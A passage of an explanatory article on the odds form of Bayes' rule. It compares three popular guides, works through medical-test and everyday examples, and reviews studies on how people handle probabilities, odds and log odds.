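# Bayes' rule in odds form: using likelihood ratios for everyday estimates and for AI risk

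## The odds form of Bayes' rule and three guides that teach it

Bayes' rule, or Bayes' theorem, is the law of probability that determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the problem appeared in 1763, two years after his death. Doctors, statisticians and programmers apply the rule to measured quantities. Other people apply it more loosely to questions where there is little to measure, such as whether a friend is angry, whether a plumber is honest, or whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

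Textbooks usually print the rule as a fraction with a sum in the denominator, which few people can work out in their heads. The odds form expresses the same law as one multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

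Many people outside statistics first learn Bayes' rule from one of three free introductions: the guide on the website Arbital, a video lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, or a short video by the writer Julia Galef. Only the Arbital guide is built around odds, and the three teach different skills.

### Probability and odds

A probability runs from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has an 80% chance of being false, so its odds are 20:80, which reduces to 1:4. To go back, divide the first number by the sum of both: 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5, or 20%. The usual slip is to read 1:4 as a quarter. (Bookmakers add to the confusion by quoting odds against an event, so that their "4 to 1" is 1:4 here.)

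Odds are easy to handle because only the proportion matters. Multiplying both sides by the same positive number doesn't change the odds, so 1:4, 20:80 and 200:800 are all equal.

Bayes' rule is an undisputed theorem, but people disagree about whether it makes sense to give a probability to a one-off event. Galef discusses this in a podcast interview with You Are Not So Smart (*Transcript*). A die can be rolled many times, but nobody can rerun a presidency to count how often inflation rises, so some philosophers refuse to speak of a probability in such cases. Galef treats probability as a feature of a person's knowledge. If one person peeks at a tossed coin and another does not, the first may be almost certain of tails while the second says 50%, and neither is mistaken. Galef suggests defining a person's probability by the odds at which they would bet, which gives the number a definite meaning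 but doesn't guarantee that it is a good estimate.

### Deriving the odds form

Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E|H) for the probability of E if H is true. There are two routes to the probability that H and E are both true: P(E) × P(H|E), and P(H) × P(E|H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives the standard form of Bayes' rule:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The claim's negation, not-H, obeys the same rule:

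P(not-H|E) = P(not-H) × P(E|not-H) / P(E)

Now divide the first line by the second. P(E) sits underneath both, so it cancels:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

From left to right, those are the posterior odds, the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates the result with an invented disease. In a group of patients, 20% are sick. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and for 30% of the healthy. The prior odds are 1:4, and the likelihood ratio is 90:30, or 3:1. So

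(1:4) × (3:1) = (3:4)

and 3/(3 + 4) is about 43%. A count of patients confirms it. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 18 of those test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those test positive. That makes 42 positives, of whom 18 are sick, and 18/42 is again 43%.

The 42% is P(E), the share of all patients who test positive, and the odds calculation never uses it. Converting the odds to a percentage still requires an addition, 3 + 4, but only once, at the end, and with small whole numbers. Someone with several pieces of evidence can wait to add until they have used them all, and someone who only wants to know which of two explanations is more likely can skip the addition.

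A negative result works the same way. The test misses 10% of the sick and clears 70% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1:7. The odds of being sick fall to (1:4) × (1:7) = 1:28, a probability of a little over 3%.

How much a given ratio moves the percentage depends on where the percentage started. Here is the effect of the same 3:1 evidence on five different priors:

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
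|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 1:33 | 3% |
| 10% | 1:9 | 1:3 | 25% |
| 20% | 1:4 | 3:4 | 43% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 3:1 | 75% |
| 90% | 9:1 | 27:1 | 96% |

The odds form also works for rival explanations that do not cover every possibility. Yudkowsky (2016) uses suspects from a murder-mystery board game as an example in *Bayes' rule*, a reference page for the same guide. Reverend Green starts with an 80% chance of being the killer, Mrs. White with 8% and Colonel Mustard with 4%, which is 20:2:1. The weapon is a wrench, which they would have chosen with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 30%, or 2:3:1. Multiplying the matching terms gives 40:6:1. Green is now 40 times as likely as Mustard to be guilty, whatever one assumes about the suspects who make up the remaining 8%. The calculation does not give Green's probability of guilt, which also depends on how likely those other suspects were to choose the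 wrench.

### The Arbital guide and its waterfall

These examples belong to a longer course that Yudkowsky and others published on Arbital in 2016. On the entry page, Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, readers choose which of four descriptions fits them and get a matching path. The basic path has three pages, on counting cases, waterfalls, and the odds form. An eight-page path adds what the rule implies for science and for extraordinary claims. The full path has twelve pages and includes other versions of the rule, such as the log-odds form, in which you add evidence instead of multiplying it. Readers comfortable with algebra can take a single page, Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*.

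The guide's central picture comes from Yudkowsky's *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (2016). Two streams approach a waterfall, a red one carrying 20 gallons a second and a blue one carrying 80. Some of the water drains off along the way, so only 90% of the red water and 30% of the blue water reach the pool at the bottom. The red stream represents sick patients, the blue stream healthy ones, and the pool everyone who tests positive. The problem is to find what share of the pool is red.

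If the streams carried 200 and 800 gallons, or 20,000 and 80,000, the pool would be larger but the same colour. If only 45% of the red and 15% of the blue got through, the pool would be half its original size and still the same colour. So a positive result carries the same weight from a test that catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy as from one that catches 45% and flags 15%. The second test is worse because it misses more than half of the sick, which makes its negative results weaker evidence. People therefore find it hard to believe that its positive results are just as strong.

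Some commenters on Yudkowsky's page had trouble with the diagram. Katriel Friedman objected that it still labels each stream with its own percentage, when only the ratio between them matters, which was the point Friedman had been stuck on. Robert Eidschun suggested fixing this by letting an unknown fraction f of the blue water through, and 3f of the red. The pool then holds 3f × 20 = 60f of red and f × 80 = 80f of blue, which is 3:4 for any f. Several other readers did not follow the last step and asked where the 7 in 3/7 came from.

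The page also sets an exercise. In a batch of widgets, 10% are bad, and sparks come from 12% of the bad widgets and 4% of the good ones. The likelihood ratio of 3 moves the odds that a sparking widget is bad from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. Yudkowsky comments that the widget is still probably good, but that it would be a mistake to ignore the sparks, because the chance of a bad widget has more than doubled and a second warning sign would start from 25%.

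The guide replaced an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Bayes' Theorem*, which taught the rule through mammogram examples, using counts and percentages. That essay now opens with a notice that it is obsolete, urging readers to go to Arbital instead. Arbital's founders hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but the project was short-lived and stopped in 2017. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, moved Arbital's public pages to its own site, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains. The reading paths are still available there in a limited, read-only form.

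The only published evaluation of the guide is a short survey shown to readers who reached the end. Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn* reports that 45% of respondents would definitely send the guide to a friend who wanted to learn the rule, another 45% probably would, and 77% wanted to learn other subjects the same way. These are good figures for enjoyment, but they leave out anyone who gave up partway through. One reader reported feeling that the rule finally made sense. The survey included no problems to solve, so it is unknown whether readers could apply the rule, either right away or a month later.

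### Steve and the unit square

Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, published a lesson on the rule in 2019. It is available as a video, *Bayes theorem, the geometry of changing beliefs*, and in writing as *Bayes' theorem*. Sanderson begins with a question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about Steve, who is shy, helpful and tidy, and loves order and detail. Is Steve more likely to be a librarian or a farmer?

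Most people say librarian. Kahneman and Tversky thought this irrational, because almost nobody considers how many farmers there are. They put the ratio in the United States at about 20 farmers to each librarian. (Sanderson found much higher current figures but kept the 20 for simplicity.) If we take 10 librarians and 200 farmers, and guess that the description fits 40% of the librarians and 10% of the farmers, it fits 4 librarians and 20 farmers. The chance that Steve is a librarian is then 4/24, or 16.7%, even though a librarian is four times as likely as a farmer to fit the description.

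Sanderson then replaces the 210 people with a square whose sides are 1 unit long, so that areas are probabilities. A vertical line cuts it in two. The left strip, 1/21 of the width, is the librarians, and the rest is the farmers. Shade the left strip to 40% of its height and the right part to 10%. The shaded region is everyone who fits the description, and the answer is the share of it that lies on the left:

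(1/21 × 0.4) / (1/21 × 0.4 + 20/21 × 0.1) = 1/6, or 16.7%

This is Bayes' rule in its probability form, with P(E) written out as a sum. Sanderson advises viewers to redraw the square when they need the formula instead of memorizing it.

The lesson never mentions odds, but they are there in the drawing. Each shaded rectangle has an area equal to its width times its height. The two widths stand in the ratio 1:20, which is the prior odds, and the two heights in the ratio 4:1, which is the likelihood ratio. The areas must then stand in the ratio

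(1:20) × (4:1) = (4:20) = (1:5)

and odds of 1:5 are a probability of 1/6. Sanderson took up the odds form itself in a later video on medical tests, which a LessWrong post, *The medical test paradox*, recommended to people who had got stuck on Yudkowsky's old essay.

The square can also help two people who disagree about Steve find out whether they disagree about the vertical line or the heights. Some psychologists reject Kahneman and Tversky's verdict because the question never makes clear who Steve is. He might be an American picked at random, a friend of the experimenters, or somebody the reader is likely to meet. Sanderson admits that he meets many more librarians than farmers in a normal month. Each of these readings moves only the vertical line. For someone who meets equal numbers of both, the odds are (1:1) × (4:1) = 4:1, so the probability that Steve is a librarian is 80%. A disagreement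 about what librarians are like would change the heights instead.

### Galef's three habits

Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that trains people to make better decisions. Her video, *A visual guide to Bayesian thinking*, has an example much like the one about Steve, with a shy student on a campus that has many more business students than mathematicians. Suppose 10% of the students are in mathematics and the rest are in business, and that 75% of the mathematicians and 15% of the business students are shy. Then the odds that a shy student is a mathematician are (1:9) × (5:1) = 5:9, or about 36%.

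The calculation is meant to support three habits, which the notes to an audio version, Galef's *Bayesian Thinking*, list as remembering your priors, imagining you are wrong, and updating incrementally. In the interview with You Are Not So Smart, Galef gives everyday examples that fit all three.

Galef uses a story about a plumber to show why it is important to remember priors. She and some colleagues had rented a house and called a plumber, who was seen looking into rooms that had no plumbing. They had heard of tradesmen who scout houses on behalf of burglars. Before deciding whether to leave, they looked up how common burglaries were in the area, then asked how much more likely the snooping was if a burglary was coming than if it was not. Burglaries were rare and the evidence was only moderate, so they decided not to worry much.

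People tend to leave out the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and imagining that you are wrong is a way to find it. When a colleague, "Bob", complained that another colleague, "Amy", had been late to meetings, Galef already suspected him of jealousy and took the complaint as proof. Later she imagined that Bob was not jealous and realized that he would probably have complained anyway, since he dislikes lateness and complains a lot. If the chance of a complaint is 90% from a jealous Bob and 75% from one who is not, the ratio is 6:5, and a suspicion of 50% should rise to about 55%.

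The third habit is to adjust one's confidence slightly in response to weak evidence. After a minor car crash, most drivers can find a plausible story in which the other person was at fault, so they don't change their opinion of their own driving. The story may be true, but bad drivers crash more often than good ones, so the crash should still lower a driver's confidence a little. People who dismiss every piece of evidence because it is small will never notice when many pieces support the same conclusion. Galef also warns against the opposite error of responding to strong evidence by saying that nothing is certain.

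People who learned from each of the three guides would approach the question about Steve differently. Arbital's reader can multiply (1:20) × (4:1) in a few seconds, if somebody has supplied the 20 and the 4. Sanderson's viewer can sketch a square with a very thin strip on the left and see why a fitting description is not enough to conclude that Steve is a librarian. Galef's viewer may never produce a number, but will ask how many farmers there are and how many of them are also shy and tidy. Galef's questions have to come first for most everyday problems, because nobody supplies the numbers. They are less helpful for deciding how much to change an estimate, since without some arithmetic it is hard to tell whether "a little less confident" means two percentage points or twenty.

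A passage from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Arbital, gives some support for putting the habit ahead of the calculation. The passage is about people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Many of these forecasters know Bayes' theorem but rarely work it through explicitly. Tetlock and Gardner think it matters far more that they keep adjusting their estimates in proportion to the evidence. But they also describe the forecasters as a numerate group who could do the calculation if they thought it worth the trouble, whereas a beginner who learns only the habit can't fall back on the calculation.

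## Making one update when the numbers are known

Medical screening is the usual exercise for Bayes' rule because researchers can measure every number the rule needs. Sanderson's video *The medical test paradox* (December 2020) uses a disease that 1% of people have. The test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 9% of those who don't (its false positive rate). If a person with no symptoms tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

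1. Turn the base rate into odds. One person in 100 has the disease and 99 do not, so the prior odds are 1:99.
2. Form the likelihood ratio. Divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate: 90% / 9% = 10.
3. Multiply. (1:99) × (10:1) = (10:99).
4. Convert back. 10/(10 + 99) = 10/109, or about 9%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive, so 9 of the roughly 98 positive results are correct.

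Medical papers often report a test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, instead of its false positive rate. The two add up to 100%, so a specificity of 91% means a false positive rate of 9%.

Two mistakes are common at this point. One is to read "a 9% false positive rate" as a 9% chance that this positive result is false, when about 91% of the positive results here are false. Sanderson would prefer that doctors quote the likelihood ratio of 10 instead, since nobody could mistake a 10 for the patient's chance of being ill. The other mistake is to take the ratio for the final odds. Bayesian Spectacles' *The single most prevalent misinterpretation of Bayes' rule* warns that evidence five times as probable under one hypothesis as under another doesn't make the first hypothesis five times as plausible, unless the two started out equally plausible. Someone who made this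 mistake with the medical test would turn a ratio of 10 into odds of 10:1 and tell the patient there was a 91% chance of disease.

The ratio describes the test, and the prior odds describe the patient. If another patient has symptoms that already put the chance of disease at 10%, the same positive result takes the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. (This assumes that the test works equally well on people with symptoms.)

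### The shortcut and its limits

When a disease is rare, there is a faster method, which is to multiply the probability itself by the ratio. Here that gives 1% × 10 = 10%, close to the correct 9%. It works because a small probability and the matching odds are almost the same number: 1% is 1/100, and odds of 1:99 are 1/99. As the prior grows, the two drift apart. With a ratio of 10:

| Prior probability | Shortcut | Correct answer |
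|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% |
| 20% | 200% | 71% |

For a prior probability p and a likelihood ratio r, the exact formula is

posterior probability = p × r / [1 + p × (r − 1)]

The shortcut keeps the top of this fraction and drops the bottom. For the 1% prior the bottom is 1.09, so dropping it makes little difference. For the 10% prior it is 1.9, so the shortcut nearly doubles the answer. Very strong evidence can make the shortcut fail even when the prior is small. With a 1% prior and a likelihood ratio of 500, it gives 500%, when the correct answer is 83%. The shortcut's result is therefore a better guide to its accuracy than the prior is. If the result is 10% or less, it is too high by less than a tenth of the correct figure. If the result is more than 10%, it is better to use the odds.

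### Stating an update in words

Odds notation is awkward in conversation, so Arbital's guide includes what it calls the proportional form, which states how many times as likely one possibility is as the other. In the guide's disease example, prior odds of 1:4 become "0.25 times as likely to be sick as healthy", and a positive result raises that to 0.75 times.

The odds sound more natural with the larger number first. In an example on Arbital, a doctor tells a patient that people like them are a thousand times as likely to be healthy as sick. The test is only a hundred times as likely to be positive for the sick as for the healthy, so the patient is still ten times as likely to be healthy. For the test in Sanderson's video, the doctor could say: "Before the test, you were 99 times as likely to be healthy as to have this. A positive result is 10 times as likely if you have it than if you don't.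 So you are still about 10 times as likely to be healthy." The patient can follow this without notation and see that the starting point matters as much as the test. They could still make a mistake when converting the odds to a probability, because "ten times as likely to be healthy" means one chance in 11 of being ill, not one in 10.

### Log odds

Some people would rather add than multiply, and logarithms make that possible. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1/100 is −2. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, and Bayes' rule becomes

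log prior odds + log likelihood ratio = log posterior odds

Arbital illustrates this with HIV screening among Chinese blood donors, using figures from a study that the page does not identify. About 1 donor in 100,000 had HIV, so the log prior odds are −5. The screening test caught 99.7% of infections and had a false positive rate of 0.2%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 500. The logarithm of 500 is about 2.7. Then

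−5 + 2.7 = −2.3

and ten to the power −2.3 is about 1/200. A donor with a positive result has roughly a 0.5% chance of having HIV, even though the test is very good. Someone who took the test because of a particular worry would need a different prior. If 1% of such people were infected, the sum would be −2 + 2.7 = 0.7, which is odds of about 5:1 in favour of infection.

On the log-odds scale, 0 means even odds, and a given piece of evidence always moves a belief by the same distance. Starting from 50%, five separate 2:1 updates give 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, so in percentages each piece of evidence looks weaker than the one before, although the steps are equal in log odds. Probabilities of 0% and 100% are infinitely far out on the scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move a belief to or from them. The unit is a matter of taste. Arbital often uses bits, where one bit is a factor of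 2 in the odds. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used decibels, which are ten times the base-ten logarithm of the odds, so doubling the odds adds about 3.

One reader commented under Arbital's page that the log-odds scale is dangerously misleading, because going from 1% to 10% matters far more than going from one unimaginably small probability to another ten times as large. That is a fair warning about decisions, because log odds measure how much evidence has come in, but what to do depends on the probability. You therefore still need to convert the log odds to a probability at the end. Another commenter similarly advised remembering where you are on the scale before making the final judgment.

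### Which format people handle best

Arbital argues that log odds should be the most intuitive version of the rule because human senses also respond to ratios. Doubling the intensity of a sound feels like about the same change whether the sound was quiet or loud. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, expected log odds to help for a different reason. They think that people without a rule to follow take one number at a time and adjust their estimate up or down, which amounts to adding. Multiplying is harder to do by feel because the right size of each adjustment depends on all the other numbers.

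To test this, they gave 30 students 18 problems about unnamed diseases in each of three formats, without pen and paper. A typical problem in percentages had a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. In odds, the same problem was 1/100 and 3/1. In log odds it was −2 and 0.48, so the answer was their sum, −1.52. Half of the students learned only how each scale works, while the other half also learned the rule and could keep looking at a worked example. In a second experiment, 36 more students, 12 per format, learned the scale and then practised on 180 problems, seeing the correct answer after each one. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

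| What the students learned | Probabilities | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scale only | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| The scale and the rule | 3% | 53% | 85% |
| The scale, then practice with answers | 4% | 35% | 73% |

When students had only an explanation of the scale, odds and log odds looked equally good on this measure, but the wrong answers were closer to the correct one with log odds. The correct answer was about 40%, and repeating the sensitivity would have given 75%. The median judgment was 70% with probabilities and 47% with log odds. Once students knew the rule, their median with log odds was 40%.

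When given percentages, students who had not learned the rule gave most weight, on average, to the sensitivity, some to the base rate, and none to the false positive rate. They left out the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which Galef tries to recover by imagining that she is wrong. Teaching students the rule made them consider the false positive rate, but they seem to have just subtracted something for it. A formula that adds and subtracts weighted percentages still fitted their answers better than one that multiplies.

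These results favour odds over percentages, but part of the advantage comes from how the problems were set. Students had three numbers to combine in the percentage version but only two in the odds version, because the experimenters had already calculated the likelihood ratio. The comparison between odds and log odds is cleaner, since both versions have two numbers and differ only in whether students multiply or add them. Even so, the researchers looked up the logarithms and turned the answers back into percentages for the students. Juslin and colleagues warn that the improvement is "nominal", meaning that people may produce better answers without understanding the scale and may not be able to use it on a new kind of problem. For example, a student may add −2 and 0.48 correctly without realising that the patient is probably healthy.

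*Simplifying likelihood ratios* (2002), an article for physicians, calls likelihood ratios one of the best measures of a test's accuracy. But it says doctors rarely use them, because converting between probability and odds requires a calculator.

Doctors may still do better with a ratio than with the usual pair of percentages. In *Communicating accuracy of tests to general practitioners* (2002), Steurer, Fischer and colleagues asked 263 Swiss general practitioners about a woman of 65 with abnormal bleeding, a symptom that means cancer of the womb lining in 10% of cases. Some doctors were told only that an ultrasound scan had come back positive. Others were also told that the scan's sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 60%. The rest were told instead that a positive result was twice as frequent in women with the cancer as in women without it. The last two descriptions are equivalent, since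 80% / (100% − 60%) = 2, and a ratio of 2 raises the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

From each doctor's estimates, the researchers worked out the likelihood ratio the doctor had in effect used. The median was 9 for doctors given no accuracy data, 6 for those given sensitivity and specificity, and 3 for those given the ratio in plain words. For a doctor who started from 10%, those ratios lead to 50%, 40% and 25%. Every group overestimated the ratio, but the doctors given it in plain words came closest. A separate question was about a positive result from a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity, for a disease that 1% of people have. The chance of disease is then 16%, but only 22% of the doctors recognized that it was below 25%. More than half chose "nearly 100%", although 76% could pick the correct definition of sensitivity.

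The case for the plain-words ratio is weaker than it first appears. The difference between a median of 6 and a median of 3 could easily have been chance (P = 0.228). When the same team reanalysed the answers in a letter, *Simple presentation of test accuracy may lead to inflated disease probabilities* (Bachmann, Steurer and ter Riet, 2003), they found that 25 of the 79 doctors who received the ratio had simply doubled their probability. So some of the apparent success came from the shortcut described above, which is wrong but happened to work because the prior was small. Doubling 10% gives 20%, close to the correct 18%. With a prior of 40%, those doctors would have said 80% when the correct answer is 57%.

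Milo Puhan and colleagues, including Steurer, compared similar formats in a randomized trial published in 2005. Doctors did no better with likelihood ratios than with sensitivity and specificity. This result conflicts with the earlier study's headline but not with its statistics, which were inconclusive.

A larger British trial suggests that handing doctors a ratio is of little use if they don't know what to do with it. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, gave 874 doctors about the easiest update there is. The patient had a 50% chance of an invented disease, and the text stated that a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 6. Even odds times 6 is 6:1, or 86%. Among doctors who had only the text, 12% got this right to within a percentage point. The other doctors had the same ratio along with a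 visual aid:

- With a nomogram, a chart on which the reader draws a line from the prior through the ratio to the answer, 26% were correct.
- With a tree that divided 1,000 patients into the sick and the healthy and then by test result, 35% were correct.
- With a graph on which the reader finds the prior along the bottom and reads the answer off a curve, 40% were correct.

The graph did best, perhaps because it leaves no calculation to do. But most doctors still got the answer wrong with every aid.

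The tree uses natural frequencies, which are probabilities restated as counts of cases, like the count of 1,000 people for Sanderson's test. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued for counts in 1995, saying that people evolved to learn from cases they meet one by one and have no natural feel for percentages about a single event. In their experiment, students reasoned correctly on 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in counts. Even Arbital's guide recommends the frequency version for explaining a problem to other people, since people found it easiest to understand in some experiments.

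The advantage of counts over percentages is much smaller among the general public. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, gave medical screening problems to 4,909 adults in seven experiments. When the problems used counts, worded as in earlier studies, at most 4% of people in any experiment gave the exact answer, hardly more than with percentages. Many people who failed had not neglected the base rate. In the first experiment, where the correct answer was 95 out of 5,045, a common response was to repeat the base rate of 100 out of 10,000 and ignore the test.

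The researchers then rewrote the problems without changing any of the numbers. They named the group each time instead of using phrases such as "12 of every 15 such women". They also introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a hint to add the two groups. Between 10% and 28% of people now got the exact answer. When they posed the problem as plain arithmetic, 87% did. Most people can evidently do the arithmetic but have trouble working out from the text which numbers to use.

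Comparing these percentages directly would not rank the formats fairly, because the participants got different amounts of help. Juslin's students received a prepared ratio and, in the best case, a worked example, while Sirota's participants had to find the numbers in a paragraph about a disease, with no instruction. Together, the experiments suggest that odds are a good format for someone who has learned the rule and wants to calculate, and that carefully worded counts are better for explaining the result to someone who hasn't. Log odds suit a person who makes many updates and doesn't mind learning a new scale.

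The psychologist David Mandel has objected to testing people on textbook problems like these, because the problems include numbers that people would have to find for themselves in real life. Nobody in these experiments had to decide which group the base rate should come from, or work out how often the evidence turns up when the claim is false. The problems can therefore show that people struggle with the calculation, but not whether they could find the numbers to put into it. When Galef and her colleagues noticed their plumber looking into the wrong rooms, they could look up the local burglary rate, but they had to guess how often an honest plumber does the same thing.

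## Judging likelihood ratios and combining evidence without data

For most everyday evidence, such as the plumber's snooping, nobody has published figures on how often it happens. The method then has four steps: asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, estimating the likelihood ratio, combining it with any others, and allowing for the chance that the source or the reasoning is wrong.

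### Asking what you would see if the claim were false

*Julia Galef on Bayes' Rule* illustrates the first step with Earl Warren, a California politician who later became chief justice of the United States. During the Second World War, Warren told Congress that Japanese Americans were a grave threat to national security. When someone pointed out that there had been no sign of sabotage, Warren replied that this was even more ominous, because it probably meant they were planning a secret attack like Pearl Harbor.

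Warren had checked that his theory could explain the silence, but not how well the opposite theory explained it. Silence was almost certain if there was no plot, but less likely if there was one, because somebody might well have slipped up. Suppose the probability of silence was 70% with a plot and 99% without one. The likelihood ratio is then 70:99, or about 0.7, so a person who had given the plot a 10% chance should lower that to about 7%.

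The absence of sabotage could support Warren's theory only if it was more probable with a plot than without one. Perhaps plotters would restrain the few hotheads who would otherwise have blown something up. But then an explosion would be less probable with a plot than without one, and Warren would have to count it as evidence against a plot. An observation and its absence can't both be evidence for the same claim, so it helps to ask what you would have concluded if you had seen the opposite.

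### Sizing the ratio

A likelihood ratio can be judged directly, without estimating the two probabilities separately and dividing. Researchers working with the psychologist Ward Edwards tried to estimate the separate probabilities for 777 invented intelligence reports but couldn't, as Edwards (1966) explains in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. One report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. The probability of that exact report is tiny whether or not a war is coming, and even smaller if the report says the flowers are edelweiss. The type of flower changes both probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The researchers decided to ask only how many times as probable each report was under one hypothesis as under the other.

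People who judge the strength of evidence by feel tend to overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler showed this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), using two decks of cards. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in mirror-image proportions. A computer chose a deck at random and showed the suit of one card, and 500 people estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. Varying the proportions gave 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02:1 to 20:1.

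Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On the log-odds scale, however, they treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. If strength means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this curve fits their answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table applies the curve to a person who starts from even odds.

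| True ratio | Treated as | Correct probability | Probability from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02:1 | 1.05:1 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.1:1 | 1.16:1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.8:1 | 1.8:1 | 64% | 64% |
| 10:1 | 5.3:1 | 91% | 84% |
| 20:1 | 7.6:1 | 95% | 88% |

The errors at the top of the table are small, but they compound. Twenty independent pieces of 1.1:1 evidence should give odds of about 7:1. Someone who judged each to be 1.16:1 and multiplied them would get about 19:1.

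Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win. They underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, when one can settle the game. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options followed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. That evidence is less direct because the researchers couldn't measure the strength of each piece of news and used the time remaining instead. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues also let people pay to see cards, and the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

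This is compatible with Galef's worry that people dismiss weak evidence, because Augenblick and colleagues limit their theory to evidence that people pay attention to and whose direction they can tell. A driver who explains away a minor crash has done neither. How people react to evidence also depends on other features of the task. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks and found that they underreacted when inferring a hidden state but overreacted when revising a forecast. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which complex settings and noisy signals lead to overreaction. Correcting every estimate by the formula above would therefore be a mistake.

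You can catch an underestimated likelihood ratio by working backwards from a belief you are sure of. In the essay *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger was called Mark Xu were at best 1:1,000,000. Afterwards, the listener would probably have bet at 20:1 that his driving licence showed the same name. Hearing him say it must therefore have had a likelihood ratio of at least 20,000,000:1. Xu suspects that working through Bayes' rule explicitly biases people towards middling values, as happened with the card decks.

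Several commenters thought the example proved less than it seemed to. One said they would be suspicious if Xu had given his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the former leader of Singapore. A joker is much more likely to pick a famous name, so the same kind of statement is weaker evidence. Marcello Herreshoff argued that huge ratios are common when they make an unlikely claim worth considering, but rare when they would make a likely claim nearly certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, checking licences can never make you more than 99.9% sure of who somebody is.

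### Combining several pieces of evidence

Arbital demonstrates the third step with a couple, Andrew and Betty, one of whom has promised to collect you from the airport. You have no idea which, so the prior odds on Betty are 1:1. You then notice three things:

- The car is blue. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive the blue car, so the ratio for Betty is 1:2.
- The driver honks. Betty is four times as likely to do that, which gives 4:1.
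- The car was there before you. Betty is twice as likely to be early, which gives 2:1.

Multiplying everything gives

(1:1) × (1:2) × (4:1) × (2:1) = (8:2) = (4:1)

and the probability that Betty has come is 80%.

This is correct only if the three observations are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know who is driving, learning one observation doesn't change the probability of the others. Arbital states this assumption openly, but it could easily be false. Suppose that Betty and Andrew honk only when they have been kept waiting because they arrived early. Betty is early on 60% of trips and honks on 80% of those, so she honks on 48% of all trips. Andrew is early on 30% of trips and honks on 40% of those, so he honks on 12% of all trips. Betty is still twice as likely as Andrew to be early and four times as likely to honk. But she honks more partly because she is early more, so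 the calculation counts her earliness twice.

The remedy is to ask how much the honk adds once you know that the car was early. Betty then honks 80% of the time and Andrew 40%, so the ratio is 2:1 instead of 4:1. The answer becomes

(1:1) × (1:2) × (2:1) × (2:1) = (4:2) = (2:1)

or 67%. In general, the first ratio can stand as it is, but each later one has to assume everything you have already counted. Satvik Beri, a data scientist who commented on Xu's essay, named the failure to do this as a major cause of overconfidence: people apply many small pieces of information and overlook the correlations between them.

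### Allowing for error

Suppose a laboratory result has a probability of 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.0001 if it is false. The ratio is 9,000:1. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that someone mixed up the samples, in which case the result had a probability of 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. The two probabilities become

if true: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896

if false: 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051

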